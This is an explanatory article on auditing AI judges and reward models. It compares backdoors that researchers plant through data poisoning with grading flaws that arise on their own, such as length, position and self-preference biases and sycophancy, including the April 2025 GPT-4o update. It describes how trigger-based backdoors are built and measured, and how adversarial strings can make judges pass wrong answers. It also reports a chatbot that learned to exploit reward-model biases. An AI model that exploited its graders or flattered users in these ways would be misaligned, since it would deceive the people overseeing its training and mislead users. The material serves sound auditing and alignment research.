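# Whether planted backdoors in AI judges resemble grading flaws that arise on their own

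## AI judges, reward models and how their grading is audited

An AI judge is an AI model that grades or compares answers, usually ones written by other AI models. Developers rely on judges because human grading is slow and expensive. Some judges only evaluate finished models. Others supply the grades a model is trained on, so their grading mistakes affect what the model learns.

Misgrading means systematically scoring answers higher or lower for a feature that should not count, such as length. Judges pick up much of it by accident from their pretraining text, the human preferences used to train them, or the training method itself, and these flaws are called emergent, or natural. Researchers also plant flaws on purpose to test audits, which are systematic searches for unknown flaws. Because the researchers know a planted flaw is there, they can tell when an audit misses it. It is less clear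 what finding a planted flaw proves, because most flaws that matter in practice were not planted.

### Scoring one answer, choosing between two

Many judges are ordinary language models with grading instructions. In pointwise scoring, the judge scores one answer at a time. Under a sample prompt in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the judge gives its reasoning and then a rating from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. Given the answer that the sky is blue because it reflects the sea, a competent judge might write that the answer is clear but wrong, and give it a 2.

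In pairwise comparison, the judge sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. If one answer says the sky is blue because it reflects the sea, and the other says air scatters blue light more than red, the judge should pick the second. This choice gives less information than a separate score for each answer would, because it doesn't show how far apart the answers are in quality. Developers can also give the judge a reference answer, which helps with factual questions that the judge can't answer reliably on its own.

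Some judge prompts include instructions meant to prevent misgrading. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reprints a well-known prompt for comparing two answers, with instructions to ignore their order, their length and the names of the assistants. Only testing can show whether a judge follows such instructions.

A reward model is another kind of AI judge. An ordinary language model ends with a step that turns its internal state into a probability for every possible next word. To make a reward model, developers replace that step with a small layer that turns the internal state into a single number, the score. The score comes without written reasons, and its scale has no natural top or bottom. Developers can generate several answers to a question, sixteen for example, and keep the one with the highest score. They can also use the score in reinforcement learning,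 which adjusts another model step by step so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

### What the scores mean

The usual way to interpret a reward model's scores is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for the outcome of comparisons. If answer 1 has the score r₁ and answer 2 has the score r₂, then

P(answer 1 preferred) = σ(r₁ − r₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose the scattering answer scores 2.0 and the sea answer 0.5. The difference is 1.5, e^−1.5 is about 0.22, and 1 divided by 1.22 is about 0.82. The two scores amount to a prediction that people would choose the scattering answer 82 times in 100. Scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would give the same 82%, because only the difference enters the formula. A score of 2.0 is neither good nor bad until there is another answer to the same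 question to set beside it.

Training also uses the formula. People, or another AI model, compare many pairs of answers, and the training procedure adjusts the reward model to assign a high probability to their choices. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of that probability. In the example, it is 0.20 if the person chose the scattering answer and 1.70 if the person chose the sea. The penalty does not depend on why the person chose, so if the winning answers also tend to contain more lists, scoring lists higher lowers the penalty, whether or not anybody cared about lists.

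To see how misgrading changes these numbers, suppose the sea answer is rewritten as a bulleted list and the judge gives every list a bonus of 1. The difference falls from 1.5 to 0.5, and the probability falls from 82% to 62%. With a bonus of 2, the difference is −0.5 and the probability is 38%, so the wrong answer scores higher.

The harm that a reward model's flaws cause in training varies. A model that learns from a flawed reward model inherits its wrong preferences, often in amplified form (Nadaf 2026, *reward-lens*), which is the main reason to audit judges. But some flaws reward text so unusual that the learning model may never produce it, leaving training nothing to reinforce (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy 2026, *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*).

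### What an auditor looks for

The standard check on a judge is its accuracy on a set of answer pairs for which the better answer is known, but accuracy alone does not distinguish random errors from systematic ones. Two judges could each be right 90% of the time, with one erring at random and the other erring whenever the worse answer contains a list. Only the second has a flaw that a model in training could learn to exploit. An auditor of the second judge wants to identify the feature that causes the errors, estimate how much it changes the score, and find out which kinds of question are affected.

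A judge's confidence in the right answers can also fall without causing any more errors. In *Reward Auditor*, Zang, Wei and colleagues (2025) therefore track the Bradley–Terry probability, which is the reward model's confidence in the better answer. They compare it before and after altering the questions or answers in ways that real use would, such as by adding extra spaces around punctuation. They count a drop as a vulnerability only if it is statistically significant and larger than a margin fixed beforehand. The fall from 82% to 62% in the example above doesn't change accuracy, because the right answer still wins, but a test of this kind would detect it.

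The harder part is deciding which features should not affect a score. Sometimes this can mostly be settled by logic. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, argue that a reward model with some ability at a task should rank a plain correct answer at least as high as a hesitant correct one, then a hesitant wrong one, then a plain wrong one, and that any other order is a flaw. Most features have no such ordering, so Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy instead use a strong language model as a stand-in for human opinion. They count a feature as a bias if the reward model gives higher scores to answers with it while the stand-in picks answers without it. This method is practical, but it misses any flaw that the reward model and the stand-in share.

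### The tools

Black-box auditing methods use only a model's inputs and outputs. White-box methods also use its weights or its activations, which are the numbers the model computes at each layer on the way to its output.

The main black-box tool for auditing judges is the counterfactual answer pair, two answers to the same question that differ, as nearly as possible, in only one feature. An auditor might take an answer, add "Hope this helps!" at the end, and score both versions. Wang and colleagues call the average score difference over many such pairs the feature's bias strength. A rewrite meant to change one feature often changes others, so they used rewriting models from three different companies, reasoning that a difference that appears with all three is more likely to come from the feature itself.

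A linear probe is a simple test for whether a concept can be read from a model's activations. Fein and colleagues built theirs by running a reward model on contrasting examples. For hedging, one example put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before an answer, and the other stated the same answer flatly. They averaged the activations for each group and subtracted one average from the other, which gave a direction in activation space that represents hedging. They could then remove that direction from the activations and check whether the penalty for hedging shrank.

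In activation steering, the auditor does the reverse, adding such a direction to the activations while the model runs and observing what changes. In a chatbot the change appears in the text, but a reward model writes no text, so the auditor watches its score.

The logit lens passes activations from a middle layer directly through a language model's final output step to show which words are already likely at that point. It doesn't work on reward models without modification, because developers have replaced that step with a layer that produces a score. Nadaf's adaptation uses the scoring layer instead, which shows how the preference for one answer over another builds up from layer to layer.

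A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few items from a very large dictionary of features. Huang, Yeh and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity*, stress that it needs no labels, unlike a probe, which needs labelled examples of a concept that somebody has already thought of. This matters in an audit because the auditor does not know the flaw in advance, but somebody still has to work out what each feature stands for.

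Model diffing compares a model's internals with those of a related model, usually the same model before some further training. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), for example, examines the difference between the two versions' activations on unrelated text.

White-box results need careful interpretation because a component can seem to contribute to a score without the score depending on it. Nadaf measured components' apparent contributions and the effect of replacing them in two widely used reward models, on about 695 answer pairs each. The components that seemed to contribute most were not the ones whose replacement changed the score most. The average rank correlation between the two measures was −0.256 in one model and −0.027 in the other, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

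### Why researchers plant flaws

Suppose an auditor applies some of these tools to a judge and reports five natural flaws. Other people can test each one with fresh counterfactual pairs to see whether it is real, but they can't tell how many flaws the auditor missed, because nobody has the full list. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) gives the same reason for working with deliberately flawed models, because with naturally occurring misbehaviour the truth is often unknown and other influences are difficult to control. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy met this problem in their bias search, which found candidate flaws in 7 of the 20 topics they tried. They concluded that they had probably not found every flaw.

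When experimenters plant a flaw in an AI judge, they know what an audit should find, so they can tell when it misses the flaw and calculate its success rate. They can also vary the flaw's strength, or make it a backdoor by confining it to answers with a particular trigger. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used planted behaviours on a larger scale in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and had an AI investigator examine every model 16 times with each set of tools. At the end of each run, the investigator submitted ten guesses, and another model checked whether any of them matched the known behaviour. The targets were chatbots, not judges, but planting known flaws in judges also lets researchers compare auditing tools numerically.

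The answer key lists only the flaw that the experimenter planted, so an auditor who reports a real flaw that the model already had gets no credit for it. A low score therefore does not always mean that the audit was poor.

Models with planted flaws are called model organisms, after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study in place of people. A drug can work in mice and fail in patients even if the mouse trial was faultless, and findings from planted flaws may similarly lack external validity, the extent to which a result holds outside the conditions of the study that produced it. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) makes explicit the assumption behind most of this research, that models with planted flaws are similar enough to deployed ones for findings about auditing tools to carry over.

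### Two separate questions

That assumption conflates resemblance with transfer, though either can exist without the other. Resemblance concerns whether planted and natural flaws are alike in how they behave, how the judge represents them internally and where they came from. Transfer is the extent to which an audit's success on planted flaws predicts its success on natural ones.

A planted flaw can be easier to find than one that arose on its own, even when the two match in behaviour and representation. For example, two judges might each give lists a bonus of 1, on the same questions and through the same internal direction, but an experimenter planted the bonus in the first judge last week, while the second picked it up during its original training. An auditor who relies on model diffing, which compares versions of a model, will probably find the planted bonus quickly, because a copy of the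 judge from the week before exists and the bonus is the main change. The second judge may have no version that differs only in the bonus, which would leave the auditor with little useful to compare, so success with the first judge does not carry over to the second.

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted the same harmless habits in language models using several training methods, and tuned the models so that each habit appeared about equally often across versions. White-box tools still did much better on some versions than on others. The experiment shows that models with matching behaviour can produce different audit results, but it doesn't directly compare planted flaws with natural ones, because all of the habits were planted.

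Conversely, success at finding planted flaws could transfer to natural flaws that have little in common with them. For example, one judge might have a planted bonus for a single rare phrase, while another has a natural, gradual leaning towards confident-sounding prose that varies by topic. An auditor who tests a long list of features with counterfactual pairs could catch both if the list includes the phrase and the confident tone, because the method depends only on a measurable difference in score. If, over many judges, the auditors who did well on planted phrases also did well on natural leanings, success would transfer even though the flaws differ.

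The two questions also require different evidence. Researchers can study resemblance by comparing one planted flaw with one natural flaw. To measure transfer, they need a collection of natural flaws established independently of the audit being tested, and they began planting flaws because they lacked such a collection.

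## What a planted backdoor in a judge is

A backdoored judge grades normally unless a particular feature, the trigger, is present in the answer or the question. For a judge that gives numerical scores, this can be written as

s(x, y) = h(x, y) + b · T(x, y)

where x is the question, y is the answer, and h is the honest score, the one the judge would have given if nobody had planted anything. T is 1 when the trigger condition holds and 0 when it doesn't, and b is the size of the bonus. A negative b is a penalty.

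In the earlier example, the scattering answer scored 2.0 and the sea answer 0.5. Suppose an experimenter plants a bonus of 3 for any answer that contains the phrase "in plain terms". Adding the phrase to the sea answer raises its score to 3.5, so the wrong answer wins. If neither answer contains the phrase, the scores stay the same.

### The parts of the definition

The definition has four parts: a condition, an effect, normal grading elsewhere, and an intention behind the flaw.

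The trigger can be in the answer, the question or both. A fixed bonus that depended on the question alone would not affect comparisons, because both answers would receive it. So when the trigger is in the question, the bonus has to favour some answers over others, such as longer ones. Szablewski and colleagues similarly divide the habits they planted in chatbots into a trigger and a reaction.

Normal grading means grading as the judge did before the backdoor was planted, so the honest score h still contains every natural flaw the judge already had. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) make this requirement precise in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*. For yes-or-no verdicts, the backdoored function may differ from the original on at most a small fraction ε of ordinary inputs, but it must differ on the trigger. For numerical outputs, they suggest requiring an average squared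 difference of at most ε on ordinary inputs and a difference of at least 1 on the trigger.

In the formula above, the average squared difference is p · b², where p is the share of ordinary answers that contain the trigger and b is the bonus, so the trigger's rarity matters as much as the bonus's size. If one answer in 10,000 contains "in plain terms", a bonus of 3 gives 0.0009. If the trigger is a numbered list and one answer in five has one, the same bonus gives 1.8, which is a general change in how the judge grades.

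A flaw can have a condition and an effect without anybody having planted it. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy found that a leading reward model favours lists in answers to how-to questions but not in general, and there is no sign that anybody planted that flaw. Christiano and colleagues face a related problem. The original and backdoored functions differ from each other in the same place, so the functions alone don't show which came first. Their definition avoids this problem by drawing the trigger at random after the attacker has chosen the original function. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), which also covers models that output a number, includes in its definition a secret key that whoever plants the backdoor keeps and uses to turn ordinary inputs into triggering ones. In an audit experiment, the experimenter's record of the trigger plays a similar role.

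### Checking that the backdoor is there

According to *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023), a backdoor must work when the trigger is present and must not significantly change performance on inputs without it. Three measurements cover these requirements. The expression rate is how often the planted effect appears with the trigger, and leakage is how often it appears without it. The third is how much of its grading accuracy the judge has kept.

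Suppose the experimenter keeps a copy of the judge from before the planting and has both versions grade 1,000 pairs of answers, each with a known better answer. In 200 pairs the worse answer contains "in plain terms", and in the other 800 neither answer does. For each pair, the experimenter measures how much the gap between the two answers' scores changes from the old version to the new one. The gap is used because training can shift every score by the same amount without affecting how the answers compare. If the gap changes by at least 1.5, which is half the planned bonus, the experimenter counts that as the effect.

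In 180 of the 200 pairs with the trigger, the gap moves at least that far in favour of the worse answer, so the expression rate is 90%. In 8 of the 800 pairs without the trigger, the gap moves that far in either direction, so leakage is 1%. On those 800 pairs, the old copy picks the better answer 600 times and the backdoored judge 592 times, so accuracy falls from 75% to 74%.

On the 200 pairs with the trigger, the judge might get only 40 right, where the copy got 150. An ordinary accuracy test would barely show this drop. If the trigger appears in one pair in 1,000, a test on 1,000 ordinary pairs would include about one, and the judge would still score about 74%.

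Leakage can be very low. In the chatbots that Szablewski and colleagues trained, it averaged 0.14% and never exceeded 1%. Models with no planted habit showed 0.02%, which the researchers attributed to imperfect test questions and mistakes by the model doing the counting. When they gave a chatbot the habit through written instructions instead of training, leakage was as high as 12.5%.

A judge that passes these checks has a working backdoor but may otherwise be unrealistic. Wang, Bau and Wallace found that chatbots that showed the planted behaviour at the same rate differed in other respects, such as how natural their written reasoning was, depending on how they were trained.

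### Backdoors that researchers have trained into judges

Studies show that data poisoning, which means tampering with training data, can plant such backdoors in judges. Rando and Tramèr (*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, 2023) trained reward models to prefer harmful answers to safe ones when a trigger word appeared in the prompt. Shen, Chen and colleagues (*The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF*, 2023) planted trigger words and sentences in reward models and reported success rates of about 86% to 90%, with accuracy on normal answers nearly unchanged. Wang, Wu and colleagues (*RLHFPoison*, 2023) planted a preference for longer answers to questions beginning with "How". Tong, Wang and colleagues (*BadJudge*, 2025) planted backdoors in language models that act as judges, and in one case the average score of answers with the trigger rose from 1.5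 to 4.9 out of 5.

In Rando and Tramèr's experiment, the trigger caused a nearly complete reversal. One of their backdoored reward models preferred the safer answer in about 74% of pairs without the trigger and 28% with it. A complete reversal would have given 26%.

The length preference in *RLHFPoison* was weaker and appeared almost only with the trigger. With the trigger, the backdoored reward model scored the longer answer higher in 64.8% of pairs, compared with 32.9% for a clean reward model. Without the trigger, the figures were 44.3% and 43.6%, and the backdoored model was about as accurate as the clean one (70.1% against 69.7%).

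The researchers then used each reward model to train a chatbot. The chatbot trained on the backdoored model wrote the longer answer in about 70% of cases with the trigger, but also in 54% of cases without it. Its answers were longer by an average of about 16 tokens (words or pieces of words) with the trigger and 9 without, so more than half of the increase remained on questions that should not have set off the backdoor. Someone who examined only the chatbot might conclude that it had become wordier in general, and miss that the judge's preference depended on the trigger.

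*BadJudge* shows why an expression rate needs a baseline. Tong and colleagues counted how often answers with the trigger received the top score, which some answers would get even without a backdoor. In one test with a stylistic trigger, the rate rose from 13.8% before the planting to 85% afterwards. Normal grading was also less well preserved than in the reward models. The researchers measured it by the judge's agreement with another AI model's scores. That agreement was 42.5% before the planting and between 20% and 55% afterwards, though some of that spread may be noise because they used only 80 prompts.

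### From an exact word to a meaning

The simplest trigger is an exact word or string of characters. A program can check for it with a text search, and the string doesn't have to hint at its effect. Rando and Tramèr tried seven different strings, one of them a single character, and all of them worked. If a judge's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, someone looking for an unknown trigger faces 100,000 candidates of one token and 10 billion of two. If the backdoor is precise, a near miss scores the same as no trigger at all, so near misses don't help narrow the search. A rare trigger is also unlikely to turn up in ordinary data. If it occurs once in 100,000 answers, a sample of 1,000 has only about a 1% chance of containing it.

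A trigger can also be a style or a type of sentence structure. Suppose a judge gives a bonus to answers written like a legal contract. Some ordinary answers will read somewhat like one, and if they receive part of the bonus, the searcher has a clue. But the cause is harder to isolate than when the trigger is a word, because rewriting an answer in legal prose also changes its length, vocabulary and tone, any of which could have changed the score.

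Broad triggers may also be harder to plant without disturbing the judge's other grading. When Tong and colleagues had full control over the training data, a rare-word trigger raised the average score to 4.9, a sentence-structure trigger to 4.7 and a style trigger to 4.0. Agreement with the other model's scores rose by 2.5 points with the rare word, but fell by 17.5 points with the sentence structure and 8.7 with the style. The researchers suspect that learning to reward one sentence structure interfered with how the judge scored others.

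Other triggers depend on topic or meaning. Szablewski and colleagues planted one chatbot habit that appears whenever the conversation is about food, and another for military contexts. *ContextBench* (2025), which tests methods for finding inputs that have a chosen effect on a model, includes language models with more abstract triggers. One model responds to signs in a system log that somebody is auditing it, and another responds to events after a certain date.

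A text search can't reliably detect triggers like these, because the same meaning can be worded in countless ways. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy define an attribute as a description in ordinary language together with a yes-or-no test of whether a text fits it. The test can be a simple pattern match for some attributes, while others need a language model to read the text.

Someone searching for a trigger has fewer plausible candidates to try if it depends on meaning rather than a specific string, and almost any sentence on the right topic will activate it. But the searcher has to think of the topic, and the test data have to include it. Questions written in 2024 contain no news from 2026, so they would never activate a trigger that depends on such news.

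Black-box searches also have a theoretical limit. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* describes a cryptographic method for planting a backdoor that a small change to any input can trigger. As Christiano and colleagues summarise the result, an auditor who sees only inputs and outputs cannot feasibly find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. The flaws planted in audit experiments are much easier to find.

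### Flaws that look like backdoors

A planted bias can work without a trigger. *RLHFPoison* includes a version of its length preference that has none, and a chatbot trained on a reward model with this bias wrote the longer answer in 73% of cases. An auditor can look for such a bias with almost any set of questions.

The distinction is less clear when the favoured feature is a word. In *Alignment Tampering* (2026), a reward model gave answers containing the keyword "AI" an average score of 5.84, versus 5.23 for similar answers without it, and preferred the version with the keyword in 76.9% of pairs. It makes more sense to treat this preference as a general bias than to call the keyword a trigger, because no separate condition switches the preference on and the word is common enough to affect a lot of ordinary grading.

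An experimenter can also add a bonus from outside the judge, using a separate program that looks for the phrase and adds 3 to the score. The formula is the same, so a black-box auditor who sees only the final scores couldn't distinguish this bonus from one inside the judge. That makes it an easy way to test black-box searches, and Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy tested their search on artificially added bonuses. It is useless for testing white-box tools, because the judge's weights and activations contain no trace of the bonus.

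Adversarial inputs are texts designed to fool an unmodified judge. Shen and colleagues made small changes to characters and words until ordinary reward models preferred the wrong answer. Every model they tried was vulnerable, though the larger ones were less so. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) uses fixed strings that can make existing judges pass wrong answers, including a sentence that imitates the judge's favourable verdict.

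Adversarial inputs can produce results that look just like those of a backdoor. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) compares paraphrases, added phrases and a backdoor trigger, and finds that all three can make a reward model reverse its preference. Christiano and colleagues distinguish the two attacks by what the attacker searches for. An attacker making an adversarial input looks for an input that is similar to a normal one but produces a different output, while an attacker planting a backdoor looks for a model that behaves like the original almost everywhere. In an audit, an adversarial input therefore exposes a weakness the judge already had.

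Finally, the planted behaviour can be in the model that writes the answers, when that model has learned to exploit a judge's errors. Anthropic, the AI company, rebuilt a chatbot from a 2025 auditing exercise that had learned to exploit known biases in reward models. To check the result, its researchers wrote 100 prompts for each bias they tested and counted how often the chatbot's responses exploited it, which gave an expression rate for the chatbot rather than for a judge. Finding the chatbot's habit is a different task from finding a flaw in a judge, even when that flaw caused the habit.

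## What emergent misgrading looks like in current judges

Because the honest score h in the last section's formula includes the judge's natural flaws, it splits into two parts:

h(x, y) = q(x, y) + e(x, y)

A judge's score is the sum of q, the score the answer deserves, and e, the judge's error, which includes any misgrading. Researchers see only the sum, and they usually have no earlier copy of the judge without the error for comparison. They therefore try to keep q constant while changing one feature of the answer, such as its length. This is much easier for some features than for others.

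### Answer order

The easiest feature to test is the order in which a judge reads two answers, because order has no bearing on how good they are. Position bias is any change in the grading that comes from order alone, and swapping the answers tests for it. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of this test for judges from four families of language models released in 2024 (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5). The judges named a different winner after the swap in 55.4% of pairs, and for Gemma the figure was 78.8%. A judge that tossed a coin each time would change its choice in about half of the pairs, so a higher rate means that the judge is following the order.

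A reward model reads one answer at a time, but that text can contain a list of options. Fein and colleagues moved the correct option between positions A and D in multiple-choice questions and found position effects of 2% to 28% in all five reward models they tested. Three are from the Skywork V2 series, and one is from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI). The fifth, an older model built on a small language model called DeBERTa, strongly favoured the last option.

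### Length

*Penalizing Length* (2025), which studies models that grade translations, defines length bias as the average score a model gives to texts of a certain length, minus their true quality. If a group of translations all deserve 2.0, and the model gives the short ones 1.9 on average and the long ones 2.6, its bias is −0.1 for the short translations and +0.6 for the long ones. Calculating the bias requires a value for true quality, which the study takes from human assessments.

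In mathematics, correctness can serve as a proxy for part of that value. Fein and colleagues collected three answers to each question in a set of school maths questions: a correct one (171 words on average), a wrong one (184 words) and a padded version of the correct one (477 words). They checked how often each reward model scored the correct answer above the wrong one. If length had no improper influence, padding the correct answer would not change that rate.

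Length made a difference in all five models. The DeBERTa model showed the familiar bias towards long answers. It did no better than chance at normal lengths but usually picked the correct answer once that answer was padded, so it was responding to the padding. Several of the newer models had the opposite bias, and were more likely to score a wrong answer above a correct one if the correct one was long. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such efforts can overcorrect.

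A simple correlation between score and length would have hidden the penalty for padding. On RewardBench 2, a general test set for reward models, the Llama-based Skywork model's scores rise with length (rank correlation 0.27), even though it is one of the models that penalise padding in the maths test. The two results are compatible if longer answers in the general test set are often better.

*Judging the Judges* (2026) uses two tests on judges that are ordinary language models. The first compares an answer with a padded version that is no better, so a judge that responds only to quality should call a tie or slightly prefer the original. The second compares a complete answer with a truncated one, so the longer answer should win. Three judges (labelled Pro, Llama and Flash in the study) leaned towards the padded answers, with bias scores of 0.40, 0.44 and 0.24, where 0 means no preference.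 They also chose the complete answer over the truncated one 88% to 100% of the time, so they can recognise completeness and still reward padding. Claude leaned slightly against padding (−0.12) and chose the complete answer 96% of the time.

Figures from ordinary answers are harder to interpret. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight language models answer 620 questions from practising doctors and then rank all eight answers to each question. Doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places higher, after controlling for the model that wrote it and its position in the list. But a longer clinical answer may well cover more, and completeness was one of the judges' five criteria. However, the researchers cite an earlier experiment in which long answers kept their high scores from some judges even when paired with unrelated questions,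 which completeness can't explain.

The usual explanation for length bias is that reward models learn it from human comparisons of answers. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, point out that annotators are told to choose the more informative answer, which is usually the longer one. Longer answers therefore win more often, and a reward model can learn to reward length in the way described earlier for lists.

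Answers can also grow longer in training that doesn't use human comparisons. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes training in which answers were graded against written criteria. About 90% of the weight was on criteria for whether the answer included something, and longer answers met more of them because each added sentence is another chance to meet one. Few criteria penalise including what should have been left out.

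*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) divides the quality a judge perceives into desirability, which does not depend on length, and information mass, which does. On this account, part of the preference for long answers is a preference for information, so an auditor has to remove that part to isolate the flaw.

Length also tends to come with other features. An answer that touches on many topics without explaining any of them is often long, so a judge that favours such an answer could be rewarding either the vagueness or the length. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) controls for length by having a model write a vague version of an answer and then a precise version of roughly the same length.

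### Hedging

The hedging penalty is how much an answer's score falls when it expresses uncertainty but its content stays the same. The penalty is a flaw when it breaks the ranking that Fein and colleagues propose, for example by putting a hedged correct answer below an unhedged wrong one. When they added an expression of doubt to only the correct answers, the five reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. When both answers were wrong, all five models preferred the one that expressed no doubt, which also breaks the ranking.

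In another test, they added a low, medium or high confidence label to correct answers and recorded which label each reward model scored highest. A well-calibrated model would favour high confidence mainly on questions it can grade correctly. The correlation between favouring high confidence and grading correctly ranged from almost zero for the DeBERTa model to 0.35 for the Llama-based Skywork model, so the preference for confident wording was only weakly related to whether the reward model could tell right answers from wrong ones.

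### Agreement with the user

Chatbots should often agree with their users, because users are often right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines sycophancy as inappropriate agreement, which means endorsing a claim, preference or self-assessment when the situation calls for correction, qualification or resistance. A sycophantic judge gives answers higher scores for agreeing in this way.

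Fein and colleagues tested a simple version of this. They kept only the questions where a reward model scored the correct answer highest. Then they added a right or wrong suggestion from the user to each question and measured how often the model sided with the user. Ideally, it would do so whenever the user is right and never otherwise.

| Reward model | Agrees when the user is wrong | Agrees when the user is right |
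|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| AllenAI (Llama, 8B) | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| Skywork (Qwen, 0.6B) | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork (Llama, 8B) | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Skywork (Qwen, 8B) | 23.7% | 95.9% |

The AllenAI model is the clearest case of sycophancy. It almost never disagreed with a user who was right, and it gave up a correct answer more than half the time when the user was wrong. The DeBERTa result is harder to interpret. That model sided with users about equally often whether they were right or wrong, and in 40% of cases it abandoned a correct answer that the user had just endorsed. It had probably reached many of those answers by luck, so any change to the question could make it switch. Its 63% may therefore partly measure unstable grading.

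Open-ended answers need a more elaborate test. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used an AI judge that first labels the user's claim, for example as valid, invalid, unsupported or contested. It then rates the response on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. It flags a response only if the claim needed correcting and the response didn't challenge it. The judge agreed with the majority human label on 92% of 299 examples.

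They applied this test to three collections of human comparisons to see whether people themselves reward flattery. For each collection, they calculated how often the more agreeable answer won and subtracted how often the less agreeable one did. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, which Anthropic collected from crowdworkers, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, which records votes by visitors to a public website, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which draws on annotators in five countries. The preference was often strongest where the user's view was reasonable. But even if most of the annotators' choices were sensible, a reward model trained on them could learn to favor agreement, including with users who are wrong.

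*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that training increases sycophancy when sycophantic answers are over-represented among the high-scoring answers that the model being trained already tends to write.

A judge's instructions may also cause misgrading. Bhattacharjee and colleagues looked for values that tend to make an AI judge favour sycophantic answers, and found that these included supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. They wrote grading instructions that either emphasised or suppressed each value, then trained a small language model on the resulting grades. Emphasising the values raised inappropriate agreement by 2.95 percentage points compared with suppressing them. The effect is modest given that they had selected the values to produce it, and randomly chosen values moved the rate in both directions.

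In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) doubt that preference training is the main source of sycophancy. They measured sycophancy in three openly documented chatbots after each stage of training. By the end of supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, the chatbots already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they would show after preference training. Preference training raised it in only 4 of 9 comparisons. These results concern chatbots, and a reward model could still learn to favour agreement from its preference data. But developers often build reward models from language models that have been through the earlier stages, so a reward model may have some of this tendency before its own training starts.

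### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Sycophancy has also reached the public. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them towards impulsive actions. The company began to withdraw the update on 28 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives its early assessment of the cause.

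OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mixture of reward signals. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, which can favour agreeable answers. According to OpenAI, this and other changes together weakened the influence of the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The other changes concerned memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI does not quantify how much any of them contributed.

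A made-up example shows how changing the weights can do this. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer 1 point above a flattering one, and the feedback signal scores the flattering one 2 points above the candid one. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the candid answer wins by 0.4. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering answer wins by 0.2. Neither signal has changed, so an auditor who checked each one separately, before and after, would find no difference.

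OpenAI's checks did not stop the release. Its offline evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial liked the new model, as might be expected if it had learned to please them. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy.

### Preferring one's own text

A judge shows self-preference when it favours text it wrote. In 2024, Panickssery and colleagues linked this to models' ability to recognise their own writing, and Wataoka and colleagues linked it to a preference for text that is more predictable to the judge. Much of the later work has tried to determine how much of self-preference is a mistake, because a strong model that picks its own answers may be right.

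Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, studied pairs of answers to checkable questions in which exactly one answer was correct. When Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer to a maths problem, that answer was correct about 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong, it still chose it 86% of the time. Both figures can be true because the model seldom got the maths wrong. For open-ended tasks, which have no checkable answer, *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares the score a judge gives its own answer with a reference judgment, which stands in for the answer's real quality.

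Even the 86% might not be favouritism. The judge probably finds the problems it got wrong hard, so it might have chosen any model's wrong answer. To correct for this, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, measure how likely a judge is to choose its own inferior answer over a better one, and subtract how likely it is to choose another model's inferior answer to the same question. On maths problems that Qwen2.5-72B had got wrong, it had a 54% chance of choosing its own answer and about a 34% chance of choosing another model's wrong answer, which leaves 20 points of self-preference, though from only 20 examples. For Llama-3.1-70B, the subtraction reduced 28% to −2%.

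Across 37,448 comparisons, this baseline accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods measured, and about half of the earlier results were no longer statistically significant. Some of the remaining self-preference is substantial, especially in the larger Qwen models.

Another way to control for quality is to keep the answer fixed and change the judge. Awuni and colleagues did this to test whether judges favor answers by other models from their own family. They measured how much more support a family's answers got from that family's judge than from the other three judges. The difference was 7.6 percentage points for both Qwen and Yi, and ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 across the four families. Comparing each judge's support for its own family with its support for the others made Qwen look heavily biased (16 points) and Yi unbiased, but that measure mostly tracked which family wrote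 better answers, with a correlation of 0.95.

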